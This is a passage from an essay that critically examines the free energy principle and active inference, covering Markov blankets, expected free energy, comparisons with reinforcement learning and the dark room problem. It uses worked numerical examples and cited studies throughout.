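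The formula for the leftover correlation shows why larger systems might come closer to meeting the condition. Suppose a system has 400 internal variables, 400 external ones and 200 boundary ones, and each internal or external variable depends on its own random selection of five boundary variables. Then 88% of the pairs of one internal and one external variable share no boundary variable, so to this approximation they have no leftover correlation.

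But a Markov blanket has to separate the whole inside from the whole outside, and the remaining 12% is about 19,000 pairs. If each influence is 0.1, the inside carries roughly 0.06 nats of extra information about the outside, compared with 0.00001 in the four-variable example. The amount is still very small, but here it grows with the size of the system.

*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) tests the idea on two standard models from physics: coupled Lorenz systems, which are small sets of equations that behave chaotically, and a network of on-off units that influence one another. Sparse connections didn't guarantee a blanket in either model. If the conjecture holds for brains, it will make the principle widely applicable without weakening it. Until then, a researcher can't infer a Markov blanket from a wiring diagram.

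### Paths instead of states

Another possible repair is to define the blanket over whole paths instead of states at a single moment. In the diary example, someone who knows the whole history of the weather, and not only today's, can learn nothing more about one diary from the other. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) takes up the newer version of the principle, which defines the blanket this way.

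This kind of blanket follows from the missing connections. If each variable has its own independent noise, a path's action (its negative log probability) is a sum with one term for each variable, and each term contains only that variable and the ones that influence it. No term contains both i and e, so once the boundary's path is fixed, the probabilities of the inside and outside paths multiply, which makes the paths conditionally independent. The starting states must also be independent given the boundary. Under this definition, Biehl's four-variable system does have a Markov blanket.

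The path version also doesn't need a steady state, so an animal can grow, learn and die without violating it. This repair is mathematically sound, but it leaves conditions that an organism could hardly fail to meet, because most physical influences between two places pass through the space in between. For example, we could draw a box around a cubic metre of air in a field, with two thin layers of air as its walls. The inside and outside can affect each other only through both layers. The outer layer can count as sensory and the inner one as active, much as Friston, Da Costa and Parr treat a bacterium's membrane and the filaments beneath it. If the box of air meets the conditions, we learn little about brains by showing that they meet them too.

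Dropping the steady state also removes the principle's connection with staying alive. In the older version, low-surprisal states were the ones a creature usually occupied. The newer version uses a probability distribution over paths from a given starting point, and a starving animal's most likely path may end in death, just as a falling stone's ends on the ground.

### Whose boundary is it?

Jelle Bruineberg and three colleagues made a more philosophical objection in *The emperor's new Markov blankets*. They distinguish the blanket in a statistical model, which they name after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from the physical boundary of an organism, which they name after Friston. Pearl's blankets help people reason about a network of variables, but Bruineberg and his colleagues argue that mathematics alone can't show that they are physical boundaries.

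The earlier tree-ring example shows the difference. Suppose rain affects a tree's growth only by making the soil wet. In a model of rainfall, soil moisture and ring width, soil moisture is a Markov blanket between the other two, but the soil isn't the tree's physical boundary. If a climate scientist then adds cloud cover, which brings rain and also blocks the sunlight the tree needs, soil moisture no longer separates rainfall from ring width, even though only the model has changed.

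A defender can reply that good models leave out nothing important, so their blankets do follow real boundaries. This is plausible for a cell membrane. But the argument doesn't pick out one boundary, because the number of possible blankets grows very quickly with the number of parts in a system, as *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) points out.

That paper presents an algorithm for finding blankets, including ones that move. It labels each part of a system as internal, external or boundary and lets the labels change over time, although no part can go straight from internal to external. This suits living things, which replace the material in their membranes and skin. But the algorithm assumes that the system's dynamics have a blanket and looks for the best one. To find out whether a blanket exists, a researcher would also have to fit a model without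 one and compare how well the two models predict new data.

### What would count against it in a brain

A neuroscientist could test the steady-state version on a brain by recording the same neurons for a long time and checking whether the distribution of their activity stays the same. In mice, the neurons that respond to a given smell can change over a few weeks, which neuroscientists call representational drift. This drift counts against a steady state over those weeks, but it isn't decisive, because the activity could be wandering slowly through a fixed distribution that would take months to observe.

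The neuroscientist could also test the Markov blanket by recording the senses, muscles, brain and surroundings at the same time. If brain activity still improved predictions about the surroundings once the sensory and muscle states were known, the blanket condition would fail for that boundary. This test is far from feasible in people, because each optic nerve has about a million fibres and any unrecorded fibre could carry the extra information. Failing to find a dependence would also be hard to interpret, since a weak one might take hundreds of thousands of measurements to detect.

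In the path version, a boundary is not a Markov blanket if an influence can bypass it. Doctors routinely produce an influence on the brain by holding a magnetic coil over a patient's scalp and sending a pulse that drives currents in the cortex, which can make a finger twitch. If a theorist defines the brain's boundary as its sense organs and muscles, that boundary is not a Markov blanket, because the pulse affects the cortex without going through them.

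The theorist can reply that the neurons under the coil are now sensory states, but this means redrawing the boundary after seeing the result, just as the experimenter at the hedge chose the listener's prior after hearing her answer. The path version makes a falsifiable claim only if someone fixes the boundary beforehand.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, would be a better place to start. Researchers can already record from many of these neurons at once while the worm moves. They could treat its sensory neurons and muscles as the boundary, then check whether data from the remaining neurons improve predictions about the worm's surroundings beyond what the boundary alone provides. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a worm or on any brain, and both sides have argued mainly from equations and simulations.

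## Whether the principle predicts how agents act

The free energy principle does not predict whether a worm will turn left or right, even if the worm is known to have a steady state and a Markov blanket. To make such predictions, researchers use the planning versions of active inference, which score each course of action by its expected free energy. If this score follows from the principle, the principle constrains behaviour. If the score is a further assumption, experiments on choice can test that assumption but not the principle.

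### How expected free energy scores an action

For a course of action π, which researchers in this field call a policy, the expected free energy is

G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o) || q(s|π))]

E is an average over the observations o that the agent expects if it follows π. C(o) represents the agent's prior preferences, which the modeller supplies. The agent favours outcomes that have a high probability under C, so the first term is low when π is likely to produce them.

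The second term is the expected information gain. The agent's belief about the hidden causes s is q(s|π) before it acts and q(s|o) after an observation. The KL divergence measures how far the observation would move that belief. Because of the minus sign, the more the agent expects to learn from a policy, the lower and therefore better the policy's score.

Before the listener at the hedge hears anything, her expected gain from listening is 0.193 nats, because a foxlike cry and a catlike cry would each move her belief by that amount. She would gain nothing from listening to a loudspeaker that played one of the two cries at random.

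As in the rats' maze, the agent chooses a policy with probability proportional to exp(−γG). If the listener likes both cries equally, G is 0.193 lower for the hedge than for the loudspeaker. She would then choose the hedge 55% of the time if γ is 1 and 87% if γ is 10.

### Does the score follow from the principle?

Defenders of active inference have argued that the principle predicts how agents act. According to the principle, all of an organism's internal states change to minimise free energy, including those that determine what it does next. So an organism must expect itself to choose actions that will keep its free energy low, since otherwise it would not minimise free energy. It doesn't know its future observations, so it has to average over them, and the result is supposed to be expected free energy.

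Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, questioned the last step. They extended the ordinary definition of free energy to future observations with as little change as possible, so that it would still measure the gap between a belief and a generative model and still be an upper bound on surprisal. The quantity that meets both conditions, which they call the free energy of the future, does not reward gathering information.

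Ordinary free energy penalizes complexity, which is how far a belief moves from the prior. Expected information gain is the same movement averaged over future observations, but expected free energy rewards it. Millidge and colleagues show that expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, and they conclude that the reward for information is built into the definition.

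They also proposed a third score, the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the agent's predictions diverge from its desires. The table gives all three scores for the listener, assuming she likes both cries equally and updates her beliefs correctly.

| Score | Real cry from the hedge | Random cry from the loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.693 | 0.693 |
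| Expected free energy | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0 | 0 |

Only expected free energy gives her a reason to prefer the hedge. Under the free energy of the future, the real cry adds 0.193 in complexity but reduces inaccuracy by the same amount, so she is indifferent. Millidge and colleagues describe an agent that uses this score as exploring as little as possible. That is too strong for this case, although the two amounts might not cancel out if the modeller wrote the preferences differently.

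The table also shows why it matters whether a score is an upper bound. Measured by her preferences, the average surprisal of what she hears is 0.693 nats in both places. Choosing the hedge lowers her expected free energy to 0.500 but leaves her expected surprisal unchanged. If organisms have to keep surprisal low, that requirement gives her no reason to listen to the hedge.

A defender could point out that learning about the animal now often helps her avoid surprises later. But that benefit depends on what she can do with the knowledge, whereas under expected free energy she gets the 0.193-nat credit even if she is about to leave and never come back. Millidge and colleagues suspect that a principled account of exploration would have to link several time steps and include what the agent learns between them. Their analysis covers only discrete-time models, and they say a derivation might exist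 in continuous time.

Unlike expected free energy, the free energy of the expected future turns into ordinary free energy once an observation has arrived, so an agent could use one quantity for both perception and planning. Millidge and colleagues think one could even argue that the free energy principle requires this quantity. Both scores contain the same reward for information, but the free energy of the expected future also rewards outcomes that stay unpredictable when the hidden causes are known. In the example, this second reward makes the loudspeaker exactly as attractive as the hedge. An experimenter could offer people this choice to find out which score describes them better, but nobody could work out the answer from the principle.

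Another derivation starts from the steady state. On this argument, an agent acts so that its future states match the distribution it tends to occupy. Millidge and colleagues object that the argument relies on another quantity, the Gibbs free energy, and that minimising it would then need its own justification. A simpler problem is that the marble in the bowl of syrup also reaches its steady-state distribution, without comparing any policies.

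Leventov defends the principle, but he treats beliefs about the future and the rule for choosing actions as assumptions that active inference adds to it. If he is right, an animal that ignored information would be evidence against that rule, but the principle itself would still apply to the animal.

### Putting the score into the prior

More recent defenders have tried to derive expected free energy from ordinary free energy by changing the generative model. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) multiply the model by three factors, which they call epistemic priors. The first favours plans that keep many future states open, the second favours states that produce clear observations, and the third favours observations from which the agent can learn about unknown features of its world. Minimising ordinary free energy with this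 model produces a planner that minimises expected free energy plus a penalty for complexity.

The mathematics works, and it lets programmers use standard inference software for planning. But Nuijten and colleagues explain that they constructed the priors to produce this result. The priors are also unusual because they depend on beliefs the agent is still working out, whereas the listener's prior in the hedge example was fixed before she heard the cry.

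The same method would justify almost any way of choosing. A modeller who wants an agent that avoids information can give each plan a prior probability that falls as its expected information gain rises. An agent that minimises free energy under that prior will avoid learning. So the derivation shows only that information seeking is compatible with minimising free energy, not that minimising free energy implies it. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) makes this step explicit, describing planning as the result of placing priors over paths so that they minimise expected free energy.

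The simulations by Nuijten and colleagues support the same conclusion. In one, an agent in a T-shaped maze could visit a cue that showed which arm held the reward. Across 200 runs, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and chose the rewarded arm. Two agents that minimised versions of free energy without these priors never visited the cue and chose the rewarded arm about half the time.

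Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, instead starts with a proper variational free energy for planning and finds that, apart from any prior habit of choosing some actions, only the preference term remains. To restore the information term, he requires the agent to gain a minimum amount of information on average. This is equivalent to adding the information gain to the score with a weight that depends on how high the minimum is. With a weight of 1, the result is expected free energy.

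This derivation does not require the weight to be 1. Suppose an agent with γ = 1 prefers an uninformative option by 0.5 nats over one that yields 0.693 nats of information. If it ignores information, it still picks the informative option 38% of the time and gains 0.26 nats on average. If the required minimum is 0.2 nats, the agent already meets it, so the weight is zero. If the minimum is 0.5 nats, the weight rises to about 2.1.

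Kouw sets the minimum equal to the entropy of the agent's preferences, so an agent with vaguer preferences has to gather more information. If the agent likes four outcomes equally, the minimum is 1.386 nats. If its preference is 0.97 for one outcome and 0.01 for each of the others, the minimum is 0.168 nats. This prediction is distinctive because standard expected free energy keeps the weight on information at 1 however vague the preferences are. An experimenter could test it by making people care more about one outcome and checking whether they gather less information.

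### When active inference maximises reward

The usual alternative to minimising expected free energy is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) worked out when the two approaches lead to the same actions. They converted rewards into preferences by making the agent's preference for each state, C(s), proportional to exp(βR(s)), where R(s) is the reward in state s and β is how strongly the agent prefers higher reward.

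When an agent always knows which state it is in, its expected free energy is the divergence between the states it predicts and the states it prefers. As β grows without limit, the agent prefers only the most rewarding states, and the plan with the lowest expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several plans do equally well, the agent takes the one that leaves the most future states open.

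At moderate values of β, the two approaches can predict different choices. Suppose an animal can have a large meal or a small one, and its preferences are 0.75 for large and 0.25 for small. One feeder always gives the large meal, and the other gives it 75% of the time and the small meal otherwise. The unreliable feeder matches the preferences, so its expected free energy is 0, while the reliable feeder's is 0.288. With γ at 2, the animal would choose the unreliable feeder 64% of the time, whereas an animal that maximised reward would choose the reliable one.

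The ranking reverses once the preference for the large meal exceeds about 0.905, so the modeller would have to estimate β from another pair of feeders before testing the prediction.

Another difference appears when agents plan further ahead. The standard version of active inference scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a rat can go left or right. The left passage leads at random to one of two doors with food behind them, one that must be pushed and one that must be pulled. The right passage gives food 70% of the time. Any fixed plan that starts with going left works only half the time, so a standard planner with a strong preference for food goes right. But a rat that looked at the door before deciding whether to push or pull would always get food by going left.

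Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard version of active inference is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans a single step ahead. A newer version, called sophisticated inference, accounts for how the agent will choose after each future observation. With sufficiently strong preferences, it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. Both proofs assume that the agent knows the rewards and how its actions affect the world and, if it can't observe its state directly, that it infers that state exactly.

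In a simulated maze where moves could fail at random, Nuijten and colleagues found that the standard active inference planner visited a useful cue in 66% of runs and reached the right goal in 61%. Sophisticated inference, another active inference planner, visited the cue in every run and reached the goal in 94%, with the same maze and rewards. Knowing that an animal minimises expected free energy is therefore not enough to predict what it will do, because that also depends on how the animal looks ahead.

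These results also affect how much one can conclude from simulations in which information-seeking agents win. In the T-shaped maze, entering the correct arm earned 1 and the wrong arm lost 1, so guessing earned nothing on average, while checking the cue first earned 1. An agent that wanted only reward would therefore visit the cue every time, provided it could work out how to use what it saw.

Kouw ran a similar maze and compared his planner with a method called Q-MDP, which chose the wrong arm in 18% of trials. Q-MDP plans as if all uncertainty will disappear without any effort to resolve it, so it assigns no value to gathering information. Beating it therefore shows that planners should take uncertainty into account, but not that they need a separate reward for information. In a third task in the study by Nuijten and colleagues, agents had to find a key and unlock a door. Agents with epistemic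 priors succeeded 89% of the time, as did a rival planner without them.

### Correcting beliefs and choosing actions

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes raises a different objection, which would apply even if expected free energy predicted every choice correctly. He argues that updating your predictions to fit the world is a different problem from acting to make them come true, and that a brain needs at least partly different algorithms for the two.

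Suppose a lizard expects a rock to be 30 degrees Celsius and finds it is 22. The lizard can use the error to work out which way to change its belief and by how much. Machine learning researchers call this supervised learning, because each observation supplies the right answer. But if the lizard chose the rock because it wanted to warm up, it can't learn from the rock's temperature what it should have done instead. A nearby log might have been warmer or colder. The lizard has to try the log to find out, which makes this a problem for reinforcement learning.

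Byrnes also thinks such a lizard is easier to describe in terms of reward, with a brain that treats warmth as a reward when the lizard feels cold and as a penalty when it feels hot. As with the thermostat, he thinks saying the lizard "predicts" a constant body temperature adds confusion and no benefit.

His argument about algorithms is convincing for animals that learn by trial and error but weaker for animals that plan. A lizard with a good model of its surroundings could work out that the log is in the sun and predict its warmth without going there, so it could make the comparison from its model instead of from experience. But even this lizard would use one quantity to correct its beliefs and another to choose its actions, because expected free energy doesn't become ordinary free energy when the observation arrives.

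Some reinforcement learning systems mix the two kinds of learning. In a common design, a part called the critic learns to predict future reward, and a part called the actor chooses what to do. Byrnes accepts that the critic gets an error signal much like the one that corrects beliefs, but says the actor must learn in some other way. He also thinks that in the human brain the critic is centred on the striatum and the model of the world on the cortex. Neuroscientists can check this anatomical claim, but they couldn't derive it or its denial from the free energy principle.

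*Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) supports part of his argument. Its simulated robot learns to predict what it will see by minimising free energy, but it learns its habits with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It can then pursue a new goal without further training by adjusting an internal variable, called its intention, until its predictions match the goal. So minimising free energy can help an agent choose actions it has already learned to perform, but in this model the agent needed reward to learn them.

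### What a choice experiment could show

Expected free energy is a definite hypothesis about behaviour, whether or not it follows from the principle. Suppose an animal can take one path to a small treat or another to a lookout, where it can see which of two equally likely places holds food. The experimenter removes the food before the animal can reach it, so the knowledge is useless. The animal prefers the treat by 0.5 in log preference, and γ is 2.

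The lookout provides ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information, so its expected free energy is lower by 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193. The animal chooses the lookout with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2 × 0.193)) = 0.60. With four equally likely places, the information gain is ln 4 = 1.386 nats, and the probability rises to 0.85.

Other kinds of curiosity would give different results. An animal might get the same satisfaction from any informative view, or a fixed amount for each place it can rule out. In the table, both alternatives are adjusted so that they also give 0.60 for two places.

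| Number of places | Information gain in nats | Expected free energy | Same bonus for any informative view | Bonus for each place ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 2.079 | 0.96 | 0.60 | more than 0.99 |

When there is only one place, the animal has nothing to learn, but it still goes to the lookout 27% of the time because its choices are partly random. If it went there 27% of the time regardless of the number of places, it would have no preference for information.

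If the animal chose the lookout 60% of the time with two places and 85% with four, that would be good evidence for a bonus that grows with information gain. But it wouldn't favour active inference over every model based on reward. Suppose a reward model gives the treat an advantage of 1 unit and adds a bonus of 2 units for each nat of information. With two places, the lookout's net advantage is 2 × 0.693 − 1 = 0.386. The active inference model gives the same value, 2 × (0.693 − 0.5), so the two models predict the same probability of choosing the lookout, as they do for any number of places.

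If log preference is β times reward, plus a constant, then reward affects choices with strength γβ and information affects them with strength γ. For any positive a and b, a reward model with separate strengths a for reward and b for information makes identical predictions when γ = b and β = a/b. If one animal seems to care three times as much about information, relative to reward, as another, its β is one third as large.

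From choices alone, an experimenter can't distinguish an animal that gives little weight to information from one that has strong preferences. This weakens the apparent restriction that a nat of information counts exactly as much as a nat of preference. The restriction would limit behaviour if someone could measure preferences in nats without using choices.

The rats in the two-armed maze went left on 73% of trials when the left arm always held food, which fixes only the product of γ and the strength of their preference. Three versions of the model fit that result equally well but make different predictions for when food becomes random and the rats can learn about it: 77% with γ at 1, 70% with γ at 0.5 and a preference twice as strong, and 87% with γ at 2 and a preference half as strong. To find γ, the experimenter needs a separate task that offers information. The experimenter can use the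 same task to find b in a reward model with an information bonus.

An experimenter can still test what the two models have in common. The bonus has to exist even when the information is useless for getting food, and it has to grow in proportion to the information gain. Each doubling of the number of places should therefore add the same amount, here 1.386, to the logarithm of the odds. The experimenter can also test an unreliable view. If what the animal sees from the lookout is right only 80% of the time, the animal gains 0.193 nats with two places and should go to the lookout 35% of the time.

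The bonus must also disappear when there is nothing left to learn, so an animal that has just seen where the food is should go back to choosing the lookout 27% of the time. If it kept returning at the earlier rate, it might like the lookout for its own sake, or it might have forgotten what it saw. The experimenter could rule out forgetting by checking whether the animal goes straight to the food when allowed.

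The modeller also has to decide beforehand whether a random outcome is noise or something to learn, as with the random food in the rats' maze. If the lookout shows only a light that flashes red or green at random, the model predicts 27% when the colour is treated as noise and 60% when it is treated as a hidden fact. The unreliable feeder raises the same problem, because an animal can prefer that feeder only if the randomness of the meal counts in the feeder's favour.

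## Whether the principle says what agents want

As a boy, Friston watched woodlice that gathered in the shade only because they moved faster in the sun. In a 2018 interview in the ALIUS Bulletin, he said that exactly the same principle lies behind the free energy principle. The woodlice are therefore a good first example for asking whether the free energy principle implies anything about an animal's goals.

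Suppose a woodlouse stays in the sun for an average of 15 minutes before moving to the shade, and in the shade for an average of an hour before moving back. It spends 80% of its time in the shade, so shade has a surprisal of 0.22 nats and sun 1.61. Anyone who treats low surprisal as preference will conclude that the woodlouse prefers shade. If we swap the two average stays, the same reasoning makes sun the preferred state. The free energy principle fits both animals equally well, so a biologist can't use it to work out which state a real woodlouse prefers. She has to watch where it goes, and the "preference" is then a summary of what she saw.

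The summary can also misrepresent what an animal is trying to do. Suppose another woodlouse searches for shade, but the garden has so little that each search takes four hours on average. Once it finds a pot to hide under, a gardener lifts the pot after an hour on average. It therefore spends 80% of its time in the sun. This woodlouse heads for shade whenever it can, yet its surprisals are the same as those of a woodlouse that lingers in the sun. The biologist could tell the two apart by putting each between a sunny patch and a shady one of the same size.

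### The dark room problem

If living things keep their surprisal low, it seems they should find a dark, silent room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that because such a life has limited appeal, reducing surprise can't be the whole point of perception and action. *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes him and tries to answer his objection.

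Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, reported that friends and colleagues always raised this objection. They answered that it was right in one sense and described going to bed well, but that nobody can stay in the room indefinitely. The person eventually becomes dehydrated or runs low on blood sugar, and these are surprising states.

This answer explains why an animal would leave the dark to drink, but it suggests that the animal would go back as soon as it had drunk. Well-fed rats, however, explore a new box. The philosopher Colin Klein has also pointed out that someone lying in the dark can accurately predict that his hunger will get steadily worse until he dies. If only prediction error motivated him, he would have no reason to get up even for food.

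*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) gives a better answer, written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston distinguishes the variability of what an animal senses from its improbability under the animal's own model. A dark room has very little variability, but it is still surprising to an animal whose model gives darkness a low probability.

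Suppose a daylight animal's model assigns darkness a probability of 0.05 and divides the remaining 0.95 equally among four kinds of lit scene. A cave animal's model assigns darkness 0.95 and divides the remaining 0.05 among the same four scenes. The table gives the results in nats.

| Surroundings | Variability (entropy) | Average surprisal for the daylight animal | Average surprisal for the cave animal |
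|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Four lit scenes, equally often | 1.39 | 1.44 | 4.38 |

The daylight animal lowers its surprisal by leaving the dark room, and the cave animal does so by staying. Friston notes that some animals do live in caves, and says that creatures that predict "rich stimulating environments" will leave the room as soon as they can.

This refutes the claim that the free energy principle implies that everything should sit in the dark. But the answer depends entirely on the 0.05 and the 0.95, which came from outside the principle. Thornton illustrates this with four imaginary camera robots meant to film a football match. All four minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, one robot tries to sharpen its outline and crashes into a barrier. Another treats blobs as normal and does nothing.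 A third avoids untextured colour and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth identifies the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees.

Friston replies that only one of the possible robots has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. But a broadcaster would choose the robot that filmed the match best, and the one that does nothing already registers very little surprise. Clark asks which of the many animals in a wood is supposed to be the optimal one. Friston says one could rank them by the entropy of their sensations over time. By that measure, a tick that waits on a grass stem for months would presumably rank above a fox, so the dark room problem returns as a problem about which animals should exist.

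### Leaving to find something out

Friston's other answer is that people act to resolve uncertainty. In the ALIUS Bulletin interview, he says the first thing we would do on entering a dark room is turn on the lights. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) develops this answer, adding that leaving the room may increase prediction error for a while, but what the agent learns outside lets it predict better later. The paper formalises this with expected free energy, which rewards information gain.

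Seth and his three co-authors say that the reward for curiosity arises naturally from the mathematics and was not added separately. However, the three co-authors had argued earlier the same year, in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, that the reward is built into the definition of expected free energy. If that earlier argument is right, a curious agent leaves the dark room because the modeller chose a score that rewards curiosity.

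The appeal to better prediction later also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose leaving the room adds 30 nats of surprisal on the first day and lowers surprisal by 0.1 nats on every day after that. The initial increase is offset after 300 days, so an agent that looks a year ahead should leave and one that looks a month ahead should stay. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), complain that Seth and colleagues never say which period matters. They give the example of a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip.

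Expected free energy can account for the patient's curiosity, because it assigns value to information that she will never have time to use. But her curiosity doesn't reduce her prediction error in the long run, so that can no longer be the justification for it. Curiosity also can't explain why people replay a favourite song or reread a poem they know by heart. To explain these, a modeller has to go back to prior preferences.

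Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry and rollercoasters in detail. They don't count this as a failure, because they regard the free energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses. That is a reasonable defence, but it means giving up the claim that the principle explains why people do these things.

### Predicting your own behaviour

The psychologists Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), object to the idea that we leave dark rooms because we predict that we won't stay in them. They are criticising predictive processing, the theory that the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction error. They accept that such a prediction would get someone out of the room, but they doubt that people make predictions about how long they linger in rooms. They also object that if we may assume such predictions whenever we need them, we can explain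 anything. We could say, for example, that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

They compare this with a 1950s argument about behaviourism. B. F. Skinner wanted to explain all behaviour by reinforcement, meaning that animals repeat what has been rewarded. Noam Chomsky pointed out that children imitate the sounds of cars and aeroplanes when nobody is there to reward them. Skinner answered that the children reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that if people find whatever they do reinforcing, calling an action reinforcing does not explain it.

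Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), answer that the relevant predictions are optimistic and have identifiable sources. An animal's body makes it expect adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and the mismatch between expected and actual blood sugar drives it to forage. Other expectations become habits through repetition, and people pick up more from parents and friends. An expectation works as a goal when it has high precision, meaning that the agent holds it so confidently that contrary evidence hardly changes it. A hunger striker's political expectations are temporarily more precise than the expectation of being fed.

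They also claim that the theory is highly testable because, once a scientist specifies an organism's initial structure, surroundings and initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This fairly describes how a particular model makes predictions. But the initial expectations include the ones that function as goals, so the scientist has specified what the organism wants before deriving anything. Whether the hunger striker eats or refuses, her choice can be explained afterwards by assigning more precision to her bodily expectations or to her political ones. The explanation becomes testable only if someone measures precision before she decides.

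In their second letter, Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room", which is dark and dull but has an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. The room would meet every expectation that comes from regulating the body, but people would probably still want to leave. A defender of the principle can add that people also expect friends and hikes. Sun and Firestone object that we can identify these expectations as optimistic only because we already know that people want friends and hikes. An ascetic might look forward to a day of solitary meditation instead.

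Van de Cruys and colleagues rightly reply that explanations in terms of desire can be just as circular. Saying that someone gave to charity because she wanted to act charitably explains very little. But this shows only that both vocabularies have the same weakness, since neither provides an independent estimate of what she wants.

### Trading preferences for priors

Friston and others who work on active inference often cite the complete class theorem to support replacing rewards with priors. According to the theorem, any reasonable way of making decisions is, under certain conditions, optimal for some prior. The statistician Abraham Wald, who proved it in the 1940s, defined a reasonable rule as one for which no other rule has an average loss that is at least as low in every state of the world and lower in at least one.

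Wald's theorem shows that, for given losses, there is a prior to go with them, but it doesn't show that losses are priors. One can often exchange the two, however, because expected loss depends only on probability multiplied by loss.

Suppose the listener at the hedge keeps hens. She thinks the animal is equally likely to be a fox or a cat, and she can go out or stay indoors. She would lose 4 by ignoring a fox and 1 by going out for a cat. Her expected loss is 0.5 × 4 = 2 if she stays in and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if she goes out. Her neighbour would lose only 1 from either mistake, but he thinks there is an 80% chance that the animal is a fox. His expected loss is 0.8 if he stays in and 0.2 if he goes out.

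For both of them, the expected loss from staying in is four times the expected loss from going out. A cry from the hedge changes this ratio by the same factor for both, so they make the same decision whatever they hear. Someone who sees only these decisions can't tell whether a person cares more about foxes or considers them more likely.

Other evidence would distinguish the neighbour from the listener. If someone offered each of them a pound for correctly guessing the animal before it made a sound, the neighbour would bet on the fox, while the listener would have no reason to prefer either bet. Beliefs and desires are therefore interchangeable only within a limited set of choices, which falls well short of showing that they are the same thing.

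Active inference modellers can also turn rewards directly into prior preferences, using Da Costa's exp(βR) formula. With β at 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three outcomes become preferences of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Reversing the rewards gives the same three numbers in reverse order. The conversion works for any finite list of rewards, so a modeller can use it to write down whatever goals an animal has, but it can't favour one set of goals over another.

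### The car that learned to expect the top of the hill

In the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, a car sits in a valley and has to park on a hill to its right, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The car has to reverse up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. Friston and colleagues solved the problem with an active inference agent in 2009 and concluded that they did not need to invoke reward, value or utility.

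They first chose the distribution of positions and speeds they wanted the car to have, a narrow bell curve around the parking place. They then built a training world with extra forces that depended on the car's position and speed, and adjusted these forces until the car ended up at the parking place. The forces carried the car back up the opposite slope and then to the parking place.

The agent spent 16 trials in the training world with its own actions switched off. Random pushes moved the car, and the agent learned how the forces brought it back. The researchers then removed those forces, stopped the learning, and switched the agent's actions on. The agent still expected the car to move as it had in training, and it could reduce the resulting prediction errors only by using the engine. It reversed up one slope, climbed the other and stayed there, even when a simulated wind pushed against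 it.

The simulation shows that an agent can pursue a goal its designers have encoded as an expectation, even one that requires it to move away from the target first. But it doesn't show that goals come from minimising free energy. The researchers picked the parking place, and the agent learned both where to go and how to get there from the forces applied in training. If they had picked the bottom of the valley, the same method would have produced an agent that stayed there.

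It also matters that Friston and colleagues stopped the agent from learning. An agent that could still learn might have found that the special forces had gone and revised its expectations, which would have removed the prediction error without moving the car. They say it would be interesting to see the agent adapt. They also tried making the agent less confident in its expectations. With a little less confidence, the car rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed. With much less, gravity kept it in the valley. They compare these results with the effects of a shortage of dopamine, as in Parkinson's disease.

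*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* describes a later version of the simulation in which the agent finds its target almost immediately "when supplied with a cost-function". This agent doesn't need the special training world, but someone has to specify which states are costly.

### Wanting and expecting

People often want things they don't expect, such as winning a lottery, and expect unwanted things, such as pain at the dentist. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes called this obvious common sense and said he had yet to find a reply in the active inference literature that made sense to him.

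The philosopher Schwarz, in *The lure of free energy* (2013), had made a similar objection using the example of a slice of pizza. On a simple version of the theory, he reaches for the slice because his brain represents him as already eating it, and reaching makes the representation true. Schwarz objects that whatever makes his brain misrepresent him as eating pizza rather than falling downstairs would have to be a source of goals. He also needs to know where the pizza is to pick it up from the plate, and it's hard to see how he could know this if his brain represents it as already in his mouth.

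The second problem is that an expectation precise enough to drive action strongly also distorts perception. Suppose a lizard expects to be at 35 degrees Celsius but its senses indicate 25, and it combines the two in proportion to their precision. If the expectation is nine times as precise, the lizard will conclude that it is at 34 degrees. The 9-degree difference between this estimate and its senses gives it a strong reason to move into the sun, but it is badly wrong about how cold it is. If its senses are nine times as precise instead, it will conclude that it is at 26 degrees, which is nearly right but leaves an error of only 1 degree to act on.

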